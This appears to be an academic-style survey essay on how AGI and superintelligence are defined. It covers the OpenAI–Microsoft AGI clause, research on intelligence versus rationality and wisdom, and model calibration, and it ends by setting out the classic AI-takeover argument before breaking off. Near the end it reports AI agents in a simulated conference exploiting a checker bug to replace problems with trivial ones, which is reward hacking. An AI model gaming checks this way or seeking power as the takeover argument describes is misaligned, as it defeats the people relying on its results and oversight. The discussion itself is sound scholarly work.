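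Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good test results can come from processes quite unlike intelligence. In a study of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. The researchers found this weakness by observing behaviour, so it is a reason to use more varied tests rather than to distrust behavioural evidence.

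Some of their other evidence is now outdated or was never strong. They wrote that the models' successes in math mostly came from recombining known techniques, on problems that were often merely obscure. GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. They also cited an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that new technology spreads slowly however capable it is, a small economic effect is weak evidence about intelligence.

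The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, objects to the comparison with people. We infer intelligence from a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them. If a shop might be selling imitation fruit, looking like an apple is no longer good evidence of being an apple. Likewise, asking for more evidence from a machine trained to produce human-like text isn't bias. Maudlin is right that origin matters. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers, which assumes that the models are unintelligent, the point in dispute.

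*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls it circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then judge it by the same tests. This is a serious problem when the test questions are similar to those in training, but less so when they are new. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that writes working code is functional for coding tasks.

The Nature comment also has trouble with its own definition. It defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, it accuses them of bias towards humans, but as Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous, the definition already takes humans as its standard. To the objection that models learn slowly, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took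 one. But the example doesn't cover a player who can never learn another game, and whether models are like that player depends on whether notes count as learning.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the most useful criticism of the Nature comment. Chen and colleagues argue in the comment that models have general intelligence, and conclude that AGI has arrived. But many people use "AGI" for something well beyond ordinary AI, often superintelligence. The comment gives good reasons to think that current models have broad ability, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claimed, but it doesn't show that the systems people hoped for or feared under the name AGI have arrived.

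### A vague term in a contract

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term financial consequences, because OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring AGI. The clause had two separate faults: nobody had defined AGI, and OpenAI was also the judge of whether it had been reached. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

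The profit threshold that the companies added in 2023 was clearer, but it measured profit rather than capability. According to Willison, the threshold was about $100 billion, the total profit that investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. A company could earn that much by selling advertising alongside a mediocre chatbot, and a charity that gave away a brilliant system would never reach it.

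When the companies added the expert panel in October 2025, OpenAI announced that the revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI and Microsoft would keep some exclusive rights until AGI. But the agreement also came to depend less on the term, because Microsoft would now have access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the companies reached AGI before then. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the limits on its models would be defined by computing power, which can be measured, rather than by the term AGI.

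The panel removed the conflict of interest, but the term "AGI" was still vague. Vague contract terms such as "reasonable care" work because courts have applied them to many earlier cases. The panel would have had no earlier cases and no agreed definition, so it would have had to choose between definitions that lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This need not have been an obstacle, because the panel had to judge only a few systems and could tolerate some uncertainty.

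It never had to choose. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, a joint statement published by Microsoft confirmed that the October terms still applied. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. OpenAI said the agreement offered "greater predictability". This history is a strong argument against making a legal obligation depend on AGI without defining it, but a much weaker one against using the word in conversation, where billions of dollars don't depend on a borderline case.

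### What the replacements measure

The proposed replacements measure different things, so none of them can simply take over from AGI.

| Term | What it measures | When anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Effects on society comparable to the industrial revolution | Mostly afterwards |
| Powerful AI | Expert abilities, together with the means to act | Before release for the abilities |
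| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | The capacity to learn to outdo people at important tasks | After tests of learning on many tasks |
| Fully automated AI research | Whether AI development can continue without people | When a company tries it |
| Self-sufficient AI | Whether machines could maintain their own energy and chip supply | Possibly too late |

"Transformative AI" refers to the impact many people care about, whether it comes from one general system or thousands of narrow ones. But whether AI is transformative depends on the world as much as the technology. The same model could be transformative in a country that adopts it quickly and not in one that bans it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to every definition based on impact, including the one in OpenAI's charter, because no laboratory test can show what society will do with a system.

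Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". His description includes both abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, and actions, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the actions depend on permission, which people can refuse. The distinction matters for safety because withholding permission is one way to control a capable system. But the combined description is still useful for forecasting, because a company may well grant permission.

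LeCun and his co-authors propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which doesn't require generality, because they think a system can be extremely useful without it. They instead ask whether a system can learn to exceed people at important tasks, including some that people can't do at all. This avoids arguments about whether a system already has every human skill, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important and how quickly the system must learn them. LeCun and his co-authors also think this goal favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, and world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. LeCun has long championed both.

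Toner recommends choosing a term that fits the claim. Someone who thinks everything will change after AGI should name the event that would cause the change. Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment, and self-sufficient AI would no longer need humans. These events could happen years apart, and each calls for different preparations. Someone who means only that AI still has a long way to go can say so. If they want a single word, Toner suggests "superintelligence". That term is also vague, but she thinks it is still far enough from existing systems to indicate a direction.

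## Intelligence, rationality, knowledge and wisdom

Intelligence, knowledge, rationality and wisdom are separate properties, and people regularly have some without the others. Yet those who imagine a superintelligence often assume that it would also be well informed, reasonable and wise.

Psychologists who study how intelligence differs from rationality usually take "intelligence" to mean what IQ tests measure. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, contrast it with *epistemic rationality*, which is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and *instrumental rationality*, which is choosing suitable actions given one's goals and beliefs. Knowledge is, roughly, true belief with a good basis, although philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Wisdom has no agreed definition, but most accounts include good judgement about what is worth doing.

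A person can have one kind of rationality without the other. A smoker who accepts the evidence about cancer, wants above all to live long and lights another cigarette has rational beliefs but acts against his own goals. A patient whose unfounded optimism keeps her going through a hard treatment has a belief that serves her goals but doesn't fit the evidence. A later paper from Stanovich's group, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, requires rational beliefs to be true. This seems too strict, since a juror fooled by a perfect forgery holds a false belief because of bad luck, not irrationality.

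### Having one without the others

Ritchie (2017), in a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, mentions two favourite examples of intelligent people doing irrational things. Arthur Conan Doyle, who created Sherlock Holmes, investigated spirits and fairies, and Isaac Newton practised alchemy. Neither left an IQ score, but Conan Doyle is a good example of a clever man with badly founded beliefs. Newton is a weaker example, because people in the seventeenth century had little evidence that one metal could not be turned into another.

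A well-informed person can also reason poorly. Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have the virus. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they are infected? The most common answer is 95%, and medical staff often get it wrong too. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the probability is

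1 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Medical staff know far more than most people about viruses and tests, but that knowledge doesn't help them if they ignore how rare a disease is. Stanovich and West attribute such errors to gaps in people's knowledge of probability, so knowledge and rationality are not sharply distinct.

Someone can also plan well in pursuit of a foolish end. A man might spend 30 years and all his savings on ruining a neighbour who once cut down his hedge. He may understand the law and the neighbour's finances perfectly, and his plan is instrumentally rational if revenge is what he most wants, but most people would still call him a fool.

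### Thinking errors and intelligence

Stanovich and West built on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people make systematic errors of judgement. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, answer that the ball costs 10p, but the correct answer is 5p. These students could easily do the arithmetic, but they accepted the first answer that came to mind. An IQ test measures how well people think when they are trying hard, which may differ from how carefully they usually think.

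*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found many biases that were unrelated to cognitive ability. One experiment tested *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. The researchers told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% wanted to ban it in the United States. Other students read the same statistics about an American car in Germany, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The students with above-average intelligence were just as biased as the rest.

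Other errors are more closely related to intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) gave 331 people several tests of rationality and ten of cognitive ability. One of the rationality tests measured the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* used questions like the one about the bat and ball. The table shows how strongly avoiding each error correlates with cognitive ability.

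| Error or skill | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Myside bias, without a warning | About 0 | Stanovich and West |
| Testing a rule by looking for exceptions | 0.19 | Burgoyne and colleagues |
| Probabilistic and scientific reasoning | 0.20 to 0.35 | Stanovich and West |
| Ignoring base rates because of a stereotype | 0.33 | Burgoyne and colleagues |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.39 | Burgoyne and colleagues |
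| Bat-and-ball questions | 0.62 | *Cognitive Reflection* |

How strongly intelligence predicts rational thinking in an experiment depends on the experiment's design and on whether people are warned to set aside their opinions. Stanovich and West found that the conjunction fallacy was largely independent of intelligence when each person saw only one version of a problem and so had nothing to prompt a comparison. In another kind of task, people are told to assume that everything smoked is good for the health, then asked whether it follows that cigarettes are. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes when the instructions tell them to. They seem to be no better at noticing that they should set aside their opinions when nobody tells them, and people are rarely told to outside a laboratory.

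### How much rationality overlaps with g

Low correlations can be misleading. A comment below lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011) quotes a caveat from Stanovich and West's own work. Their participants were university students, whose admission test scores varied only about 55% to 70% as much as those of test-takers nationally. A narrow range of ability weakens correlations. If k is the standard deviation in the population divided by the one in the sample, a standard correction is

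R = rk / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

If a sample's standard deviation is 60% of the population's, correcting for the restricted range raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.32, and one of 0.35 to 0.53. A correlation of zero stays at zero, so restricted range cannot explain the results for myside bias.

Luck also weakens correlations, and many tests of bias are short. *Reliability* measures how consistent a test's scores are, from 0 to 1. Burgoyne and colleagues' test of stereotypes had a reliability of only 0.46, and the reasoning test they compared it with had one of 0.81. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives an estimate for perfectly reliable tests:

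0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81) ≈ 0.54

Ritchie's main objection concerns a rationality test that Stanovich and West developed with Maggie Toplak. Total scores on the 20-part test correlate at 0.695 with scores on a short set of vocabulary and analogy tests, so the two share about 48% of their variance. Ritchie concludes that IQ tests measure rationality to a substantial degree, and complains that the rationality test's designers did not check whether it predicts anything important that IQ doesn't.

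Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports on a twin study of 1,570 people by Timothy Bates, in which bat-and-ball questions measured the same general factor as ordinary intelligence tests. Adding a separate factor for rationality did not explain their scores any better. But Bates used no other test of rationality, and these questions involve arithmetic, so the result provides little evidence about myside bias.

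Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and a rationality factor, after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. The rationality tests also had something in common that general intelligence did not explain. The rationality factor was based on only three tests, two of them about probability, so it may reflect skill with probabilities more than rationality in general. The researchers excluded a fourth test because people who did better on the others tended to do worse on it.

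In answer to Ritchie's complaint, they also cite an earlier study in which people with better decision-making skills had fewer bad life outcomes, even after allowing for fluid intelligence. This is some evidence that rationality tests add useful information, although fluid intelligence is only part of what IQ tests measure.

Rationality is less clearly a single ability. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* found that ten biases were mostly unrelated to one another among 3,346 people. Someone who avoids one error may be no better than average at avoiding another, so a single "rationality quotient" could hide which errors a person tends to make.

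Even at Ritchie's figure, many intelligent people would not be very rational. If both scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.695, about one in four people with above-average intelligence will have below-average rationality. At a correlation of 0.54, nearly one in three would.

### What wisdom adds

Philosophers have emphasised different parts of wisdom. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates decides that he is wiser than a politician he has questioned, because he at least does not think he knows what he doesn't. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has, good or bad. Practical wisdom also requires a sound view of what makes a life go well. Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition of intelligence is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. Robert Nozick described wisdom as an understanding of what is important.

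Psychologists disagree about wisdom in similar ways, as Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) show in *Imagining and building wise machines*. In Sternberg's theory, wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing their own interests against other people's and the short term against the long term. The Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in life's important and difficult matters, including an awareness that people's values differ. Igor Grossmann, one of Johnson's co-authors, emphasises intellectual humility, seeking out other people's viewpoints and recognising that circumstances change. A humble and perceptive negotiator who works for an arms smuggler might be wise by Grossmann's account but not by Sternberg's.

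Johnson and colleagues look for what these theories have in common. They think wisdom helps people with problems that calculation cannot solve, perhaps because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen, but these often conflict. For example, a leading cardiologist could trust her own judgement or defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She needs metacognition to recognise what she doesn't know and choose between the two strategies. Metacognition also helps people look for missing information and reject a plan whose likely result is absurd.

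### Whether AI systems know what they know

Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is a particular weakness of AI systems. One part of metacognition, *calibration*, is easy to measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

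In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that remained after checks, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, while a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored 0.093.

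The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or more, but only five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues therefore distinguish metacognitive *bias*, which was severe, from metacognitive *sensitivity*, which was fairly good. A mathematician could use the ratings to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the model will solve it. Solving nine open problems is impressive, yet the model greatly overestimated its chances, so great mathematical ability evidently does not guarantee an accurate view of one's own limits.

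How well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones varies between tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models judged writers' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five models had worse Brier scores than someone who guessed at random and admitted it. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105.

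The tied Brier scores don't show that the two differed, because the score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The human was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by doing the same with 70.5%. By varying their confidence from question to question, the human cut this score by about half and Gemini by about 28%. The human therefore seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one volunteer with internet access is a very small sample.

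Models also have something like myside bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six openly available models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it made the model less overconfident. This suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from the format of the conversation rather than from an inability to judge the answer.

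Wisdom requires more than good calibration, since a model could know exactly how likely its plan was to succeed and still have a terrible plan. Johnson and colleagues want developers to teach AI systems wise strategies instead of a fixed set of values, because people disagree about values and today's may be wrong. One such strategy is to avoid an action if it would be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards. But this strategy is not neutral, because preferring inaction favours people who are content with things as they are.

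### Whether enough intelligence brings good ends

Johnson and colleagues suggest that wise machines might also be well-meaning, because people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. This is weak evidence about machines, because most people already have some sympathy for others, which humility and an understanding of other viewpoints may help them act on. Understanding other viewpoints can also serve bad ends, as when a con artist uses it to deceive a victim. If wisdom includes good ends by definition, as it does for Sternberg, a wise machine must have them, but it remains unclear whether an intelligent machine would be wise.

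Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can argue that it would be:

1. There are moral truths that reasoning can discover.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, as it would discover truths of mathematics.
3. A rational agent that knows an act is wrong will be motivated not to do it.

Immanuel Kant tried to reach a similar conclusion from the nature of rational choice. Suppose someone borrows money by promising to repay it, but intends to break the promise. Kant asks whether they could want everyone in need of money to do the same. They could not, because nobody would then believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The borrower is therefore making an exception for themselves, and Kant thinks a fully rational agent would see that nothing justifies it.

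David Hume held that reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, but cannot by itself supply the ends. He wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to the scratching of one's finger. A follower of Hume could accept that there are moral truths and that an intelligent agent would know them, but deny that they must motivate it. The agent might know that an act is wrong the way a visitor knows that something is bad manners locally, and not care. A realist can reply that such an agent has not understood what "wrong" means. But this reply casts doubt on the second premise, that an intelligent agent would know the moral truths, because great intelligence might not be enough for that kind of understanding.

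Kant's argument has a similar gap. The borrower wants to break one promise and doesn't need everyone else to break theirs. Kant replies that a reason for one person must be a reason for anyone in the same position, but an agent could accept this and still put its own aims first, expecting others to do the same. His argument for helping people is even less likely to persuade a very powerful agent. He assumes that anyone who refuses to help may need help one day, but such an agent might never need it.

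The dispute is partly about the word "rational". Stanovich's group has sometimes included adopting appropriate goals in its definition, which would make the man with the hedge irrational, but changing the definition wouldn't change what he does. Hume's side seems to have the better argument about whether the ability to solve problems and achieve goals guarantees good ends, because nobody has shown how that ability alone would make an agent care about anything new.

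Intelligence can still improve people's ends indirectly, as Hume accepted. If the man wants revenge because he thinks it will make him happy, better reasoning may show him that it won't. That can change his mind about revenge because he also wants to be happy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in the process. If making paperclips is its only goal, no other goal could give it a reason to stop. The orthogonality thesis, a premise of many arguments about AI risk, is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

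## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he left out wisdom and defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

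The blog post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes the book for hardly discussing what intelligence is and for using three different conceptions of it. Even if that is right, the definition of superintelligence still holds, because it compares performance and doesn't depend on what produces that performance.

### Speed, collective and quality

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. *Speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A copy of a mathematician's mind that ran 1,000 times faster could do a century's work in about five weeks. *Collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system in many very general domains. A million AI workers, each no better than one good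 scientist, might achieve this if they coordinated well. *Quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The gap between it and us might be like the gap between us and chimpanzees, who would probably not invent calculus no matter how fast they thought or how many of them there were.

Quality is more than speed and numbers. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computer program by hand, so a fast enough person could produce every answer that a quality superintelligence gives. But a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps, which takes a modern AI chip a few seconds, would take a person about 32 million years at one step a second. The person would also need to have the program already, and would only be echoing its intelligence, as Jones echoed the grandmasters in Block's example.

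A search problem shows how quality and speed can substitute for each other. Suppose a game offers 30 possible moves at each turn. Looking ten turns ahead means examining 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. A player with good enough judgement to dismiss all but three moves each time examines only 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Here, better judgement has the same effect as thinking ten billion times faster. So speed can replace quality in principle, but the speed required is often unattainable. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, and that most breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

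The boundary is still blurred because extra thinking time usually improves decisions. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) adds that if intelligence has an upper limit, as chess does in perfect play, minds that reach it can differ only in speed and information.

Bostrom also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, a conclusion that Wilks (2019) finds odd. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing because an AGI could achieve all three forms. But the ability to build a superintelligence does not make something a superintelligence, since people may have that ability too.

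### Ranking without a single scale

Suppose two systems take three tests, each marked out of 10. An uneven system scores 9, 9 and 2, and an even one scores 5, 5 and 5. If the tests count equally, the uneven system wins by 20 points to 15. But the even system wins if the last test counts for more than four sevenths of the total, so ranking the two requires choosing weights.

A system that scores 10 on each of three tests beats any system that scores lower on all three, whatever positive weights the tests are given. This is called *dominance*, and it does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Gopnik could deny that general intelligence exists and still accept that a machine might outdo people at everything. Rescaling the scores does not affect dominance, as long as the order of the scores on each test stays the same.

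*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) interprets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as dominance over every human by a wide margin. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows exceptions because it covers "virtually all" domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates his definition with an imaginary system that beats people in 17 domains out of 20, and uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few.

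Once there are exceptions, the weights matter again, though not much. If the imaginary system scores 10 in its 17 good domains and zero in the other three, and a person scores 5 in all of them, the person has the higher overall score only if those three domains carry more than half of the total weight. With equal weights, the three domains carry 15%.

### Which domains and which humans

No mind can greatly exceed people at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can already play it perfectly. The "domains of interest" must therefore leave room for improvement. It also matters how finely we divide them. You may be better than any machine at the cognitive task of predicting what your sister will say at dinner, but few people would count that as a domain.

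*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) calls Bostrom's definition fuzzy and suggests considering only the domains that a particular argument needs. For an intelligence explosion, those would be the domains that concern improving intelligence. This is sensible, although it replaces superintelligence with a narrower concept.

The definition is also ambiguous about whether the machine must beat each individual human in nearly all fields, or beat the best human in each of those fields. Suppose there are ten fields and ten specialists, each of whom scores 9 in their own field and 3 in the rest. A machine that scores 8 in everything beats each specialist in nine of the ten fields, but it isn't the best in any field, so nobody would need it to replace a leading expert.

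Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard by comparing the machine with groups. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a restriction like this, the experts could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

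### Why nothing is "twice as intelligent"

The word "greatly" requires some way to measure the size of a gap. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. *Ratio* scales, such as length and Kelvin temperature, also have a true zero, and they are the only scales on which "twice as much" makes sense.

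Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no current measure provides even an interval scale of AI capability. IQ has the same problem for people. The average of 100 is a convention, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than average. Even the intervals are partly a convention, because traditional tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve.

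The Epoch index works similarly. On its original scale, GPT-5 (2.65) was about 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4 (1.60). But the predicted scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. GPT-5 would then be only 1.09 times as capable as GPT-4. Lewis notes that Epoch AI later changed the scale and now gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The intervals between models also depend on the curve Epoch AI uses to turn capability into scores, and a nearly straight line fits the data about as well as the S-shaped one.

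Chess ratings look more promising because they can be converted into a ratio scale of strength, with a true zero, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. But the scale measures winning. The best chess programs never lose to people, so it would rate them as infinitely stronger, even though they are not infinitely better at chess.

METR's time horizons have a true zero too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 would be a greater advance than all previous AI progress combined. Lewis finds that implausible, and suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty.

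Lewis admits that our intuitions might be at fault, since we also perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. So the argument doesn't rule out a ratio scale of intelligence. Temperature had no such scale either until physicists had a theory of heat. For now, though, "twice as intelligent" has no testable meaning that people could agree on.

Bostrom's definition can be clear without a unit of intelligence if we express the margin in other units. Speed has a ratio scale, and so does the number of workers that a machine could replace. Genewein and colleagues' standard uses both. If 30,000 experts work for ten years and a machine does better in one year, it has done more than 300,000 person-years of work in that year.

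### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could be faster than people but denies that they could be fundamentally more intelligent. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he starts from the fact that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program given enough time and memory. People could add speed and memory with the same technology the machines use. If some concept seemed to need special brain hardware, that hardware could only be another computer, and an artificial device could do the same job. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything any other mind can.

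The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that more than a fifth of American adults cannot do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, so it is hard to believe that they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that with so many people affected, the obstacle must be what they have learned and want to learn, not their brains.

A more serious difficulty comes from Deutsch's own guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind. If so, apes have good enough hardware and still don't understand quantum mechanics. The limit would then lie in their program, so the universality of the hardware does not show that the human program can reach every explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, but neither his view nor Deutsch's has been proved.

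Deutsch's view would rule out only the most extreme kind of quality superintelligence, one with ideas that no enhanced person could ever grasp. It would not rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. As a commenter argues in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, limits of quantity can amount to limits of quality. For example, someone who lives to 80 cannot learn a theory that takes 500 years to learn.

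### Hard problems, chaos and slow experiments

Other limits apply to any mind. Some problems appear to need a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, making a computer 1,000 times faster raises the largest n it can handle in a given time by only about ten. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess. They add that this hardly matters, because approximate methods already play superbly. They also say that nobody can generally tell in advance which problems have good approximate solutions. Beliefs about which problems are hard may also be wrong. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

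Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence could not overcome this limit by thinking harder, but it might manage without long-range forecasts by constantly updating short-range ones or choosing plans that work in any weather.

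Slow experiments are a more practical constraint, especially on speed superintelligence. If a new drug takes four years of thought and six years of trials, thinking 1,000 times faster reduces the total from ten years to just over six. Quality superintelligence could help more, because a better scientist may learn from two trials what others learn from five. Genewein and colleagues expect capable AI to need fewer experiments, but any mind can infer only so much from a given amount of data.

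All these limits count against an all-powerful machine, but they only count against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it if people are already close to the limits in most domains. People were not close to them in mathematics, at least.

### The proofs of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and two organisations responsible for the checking software endorsed it the next day. That year AI also proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes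 equations can break down in finite time, and settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers.

These results are strong evidence that AI can do mathematics beyond what people had managed. They don't show how far beyond, since solving a problem that everyone else failed to solve shows only that the solver did better. Claude also didn't work alone on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

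It is also unclear which form of superiority the proof displays. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. But a version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has also checked it by computer. At the same pace, someone could read that version in under a month, though understanding it would take longer. Until mathematicians understand it, they cannot say whether Claude found a new kind of idea or searched very efficiently among old ones.

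The distinction matters because Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, they suggest, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. A proof of an existing conjecture, stated in existing terms, doesn't refute the idea of such a barrier.

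Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well. It has no trials to wait for and no measurement errors, and a computer can check a finished proof exactly, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. Medicine, diplomacy and management lack these advantages. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects.

Even in mathematics, success depends on a reliable checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some protested and organised a boycott. In fields without a checker, people may struggle to tell a superhuman answer from a merely persuasive one.

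## How risk arguments depend on what intelligence is

The classic argument that AI threatens human survival has four premises:

1. AI systems will far exceed human intelligence.
2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Almost any final goal gives an agent reason to seek power (instrumental convergence).
4. Far superior intelligence is enough to obtain that power.

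If all four premises are true, a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with ours will probably try to take control and succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this argument between about 2008 and 2014. The premises rely on different abilities, so disputes about what intelligence is affect some of them much more than others.

### What each premise needs

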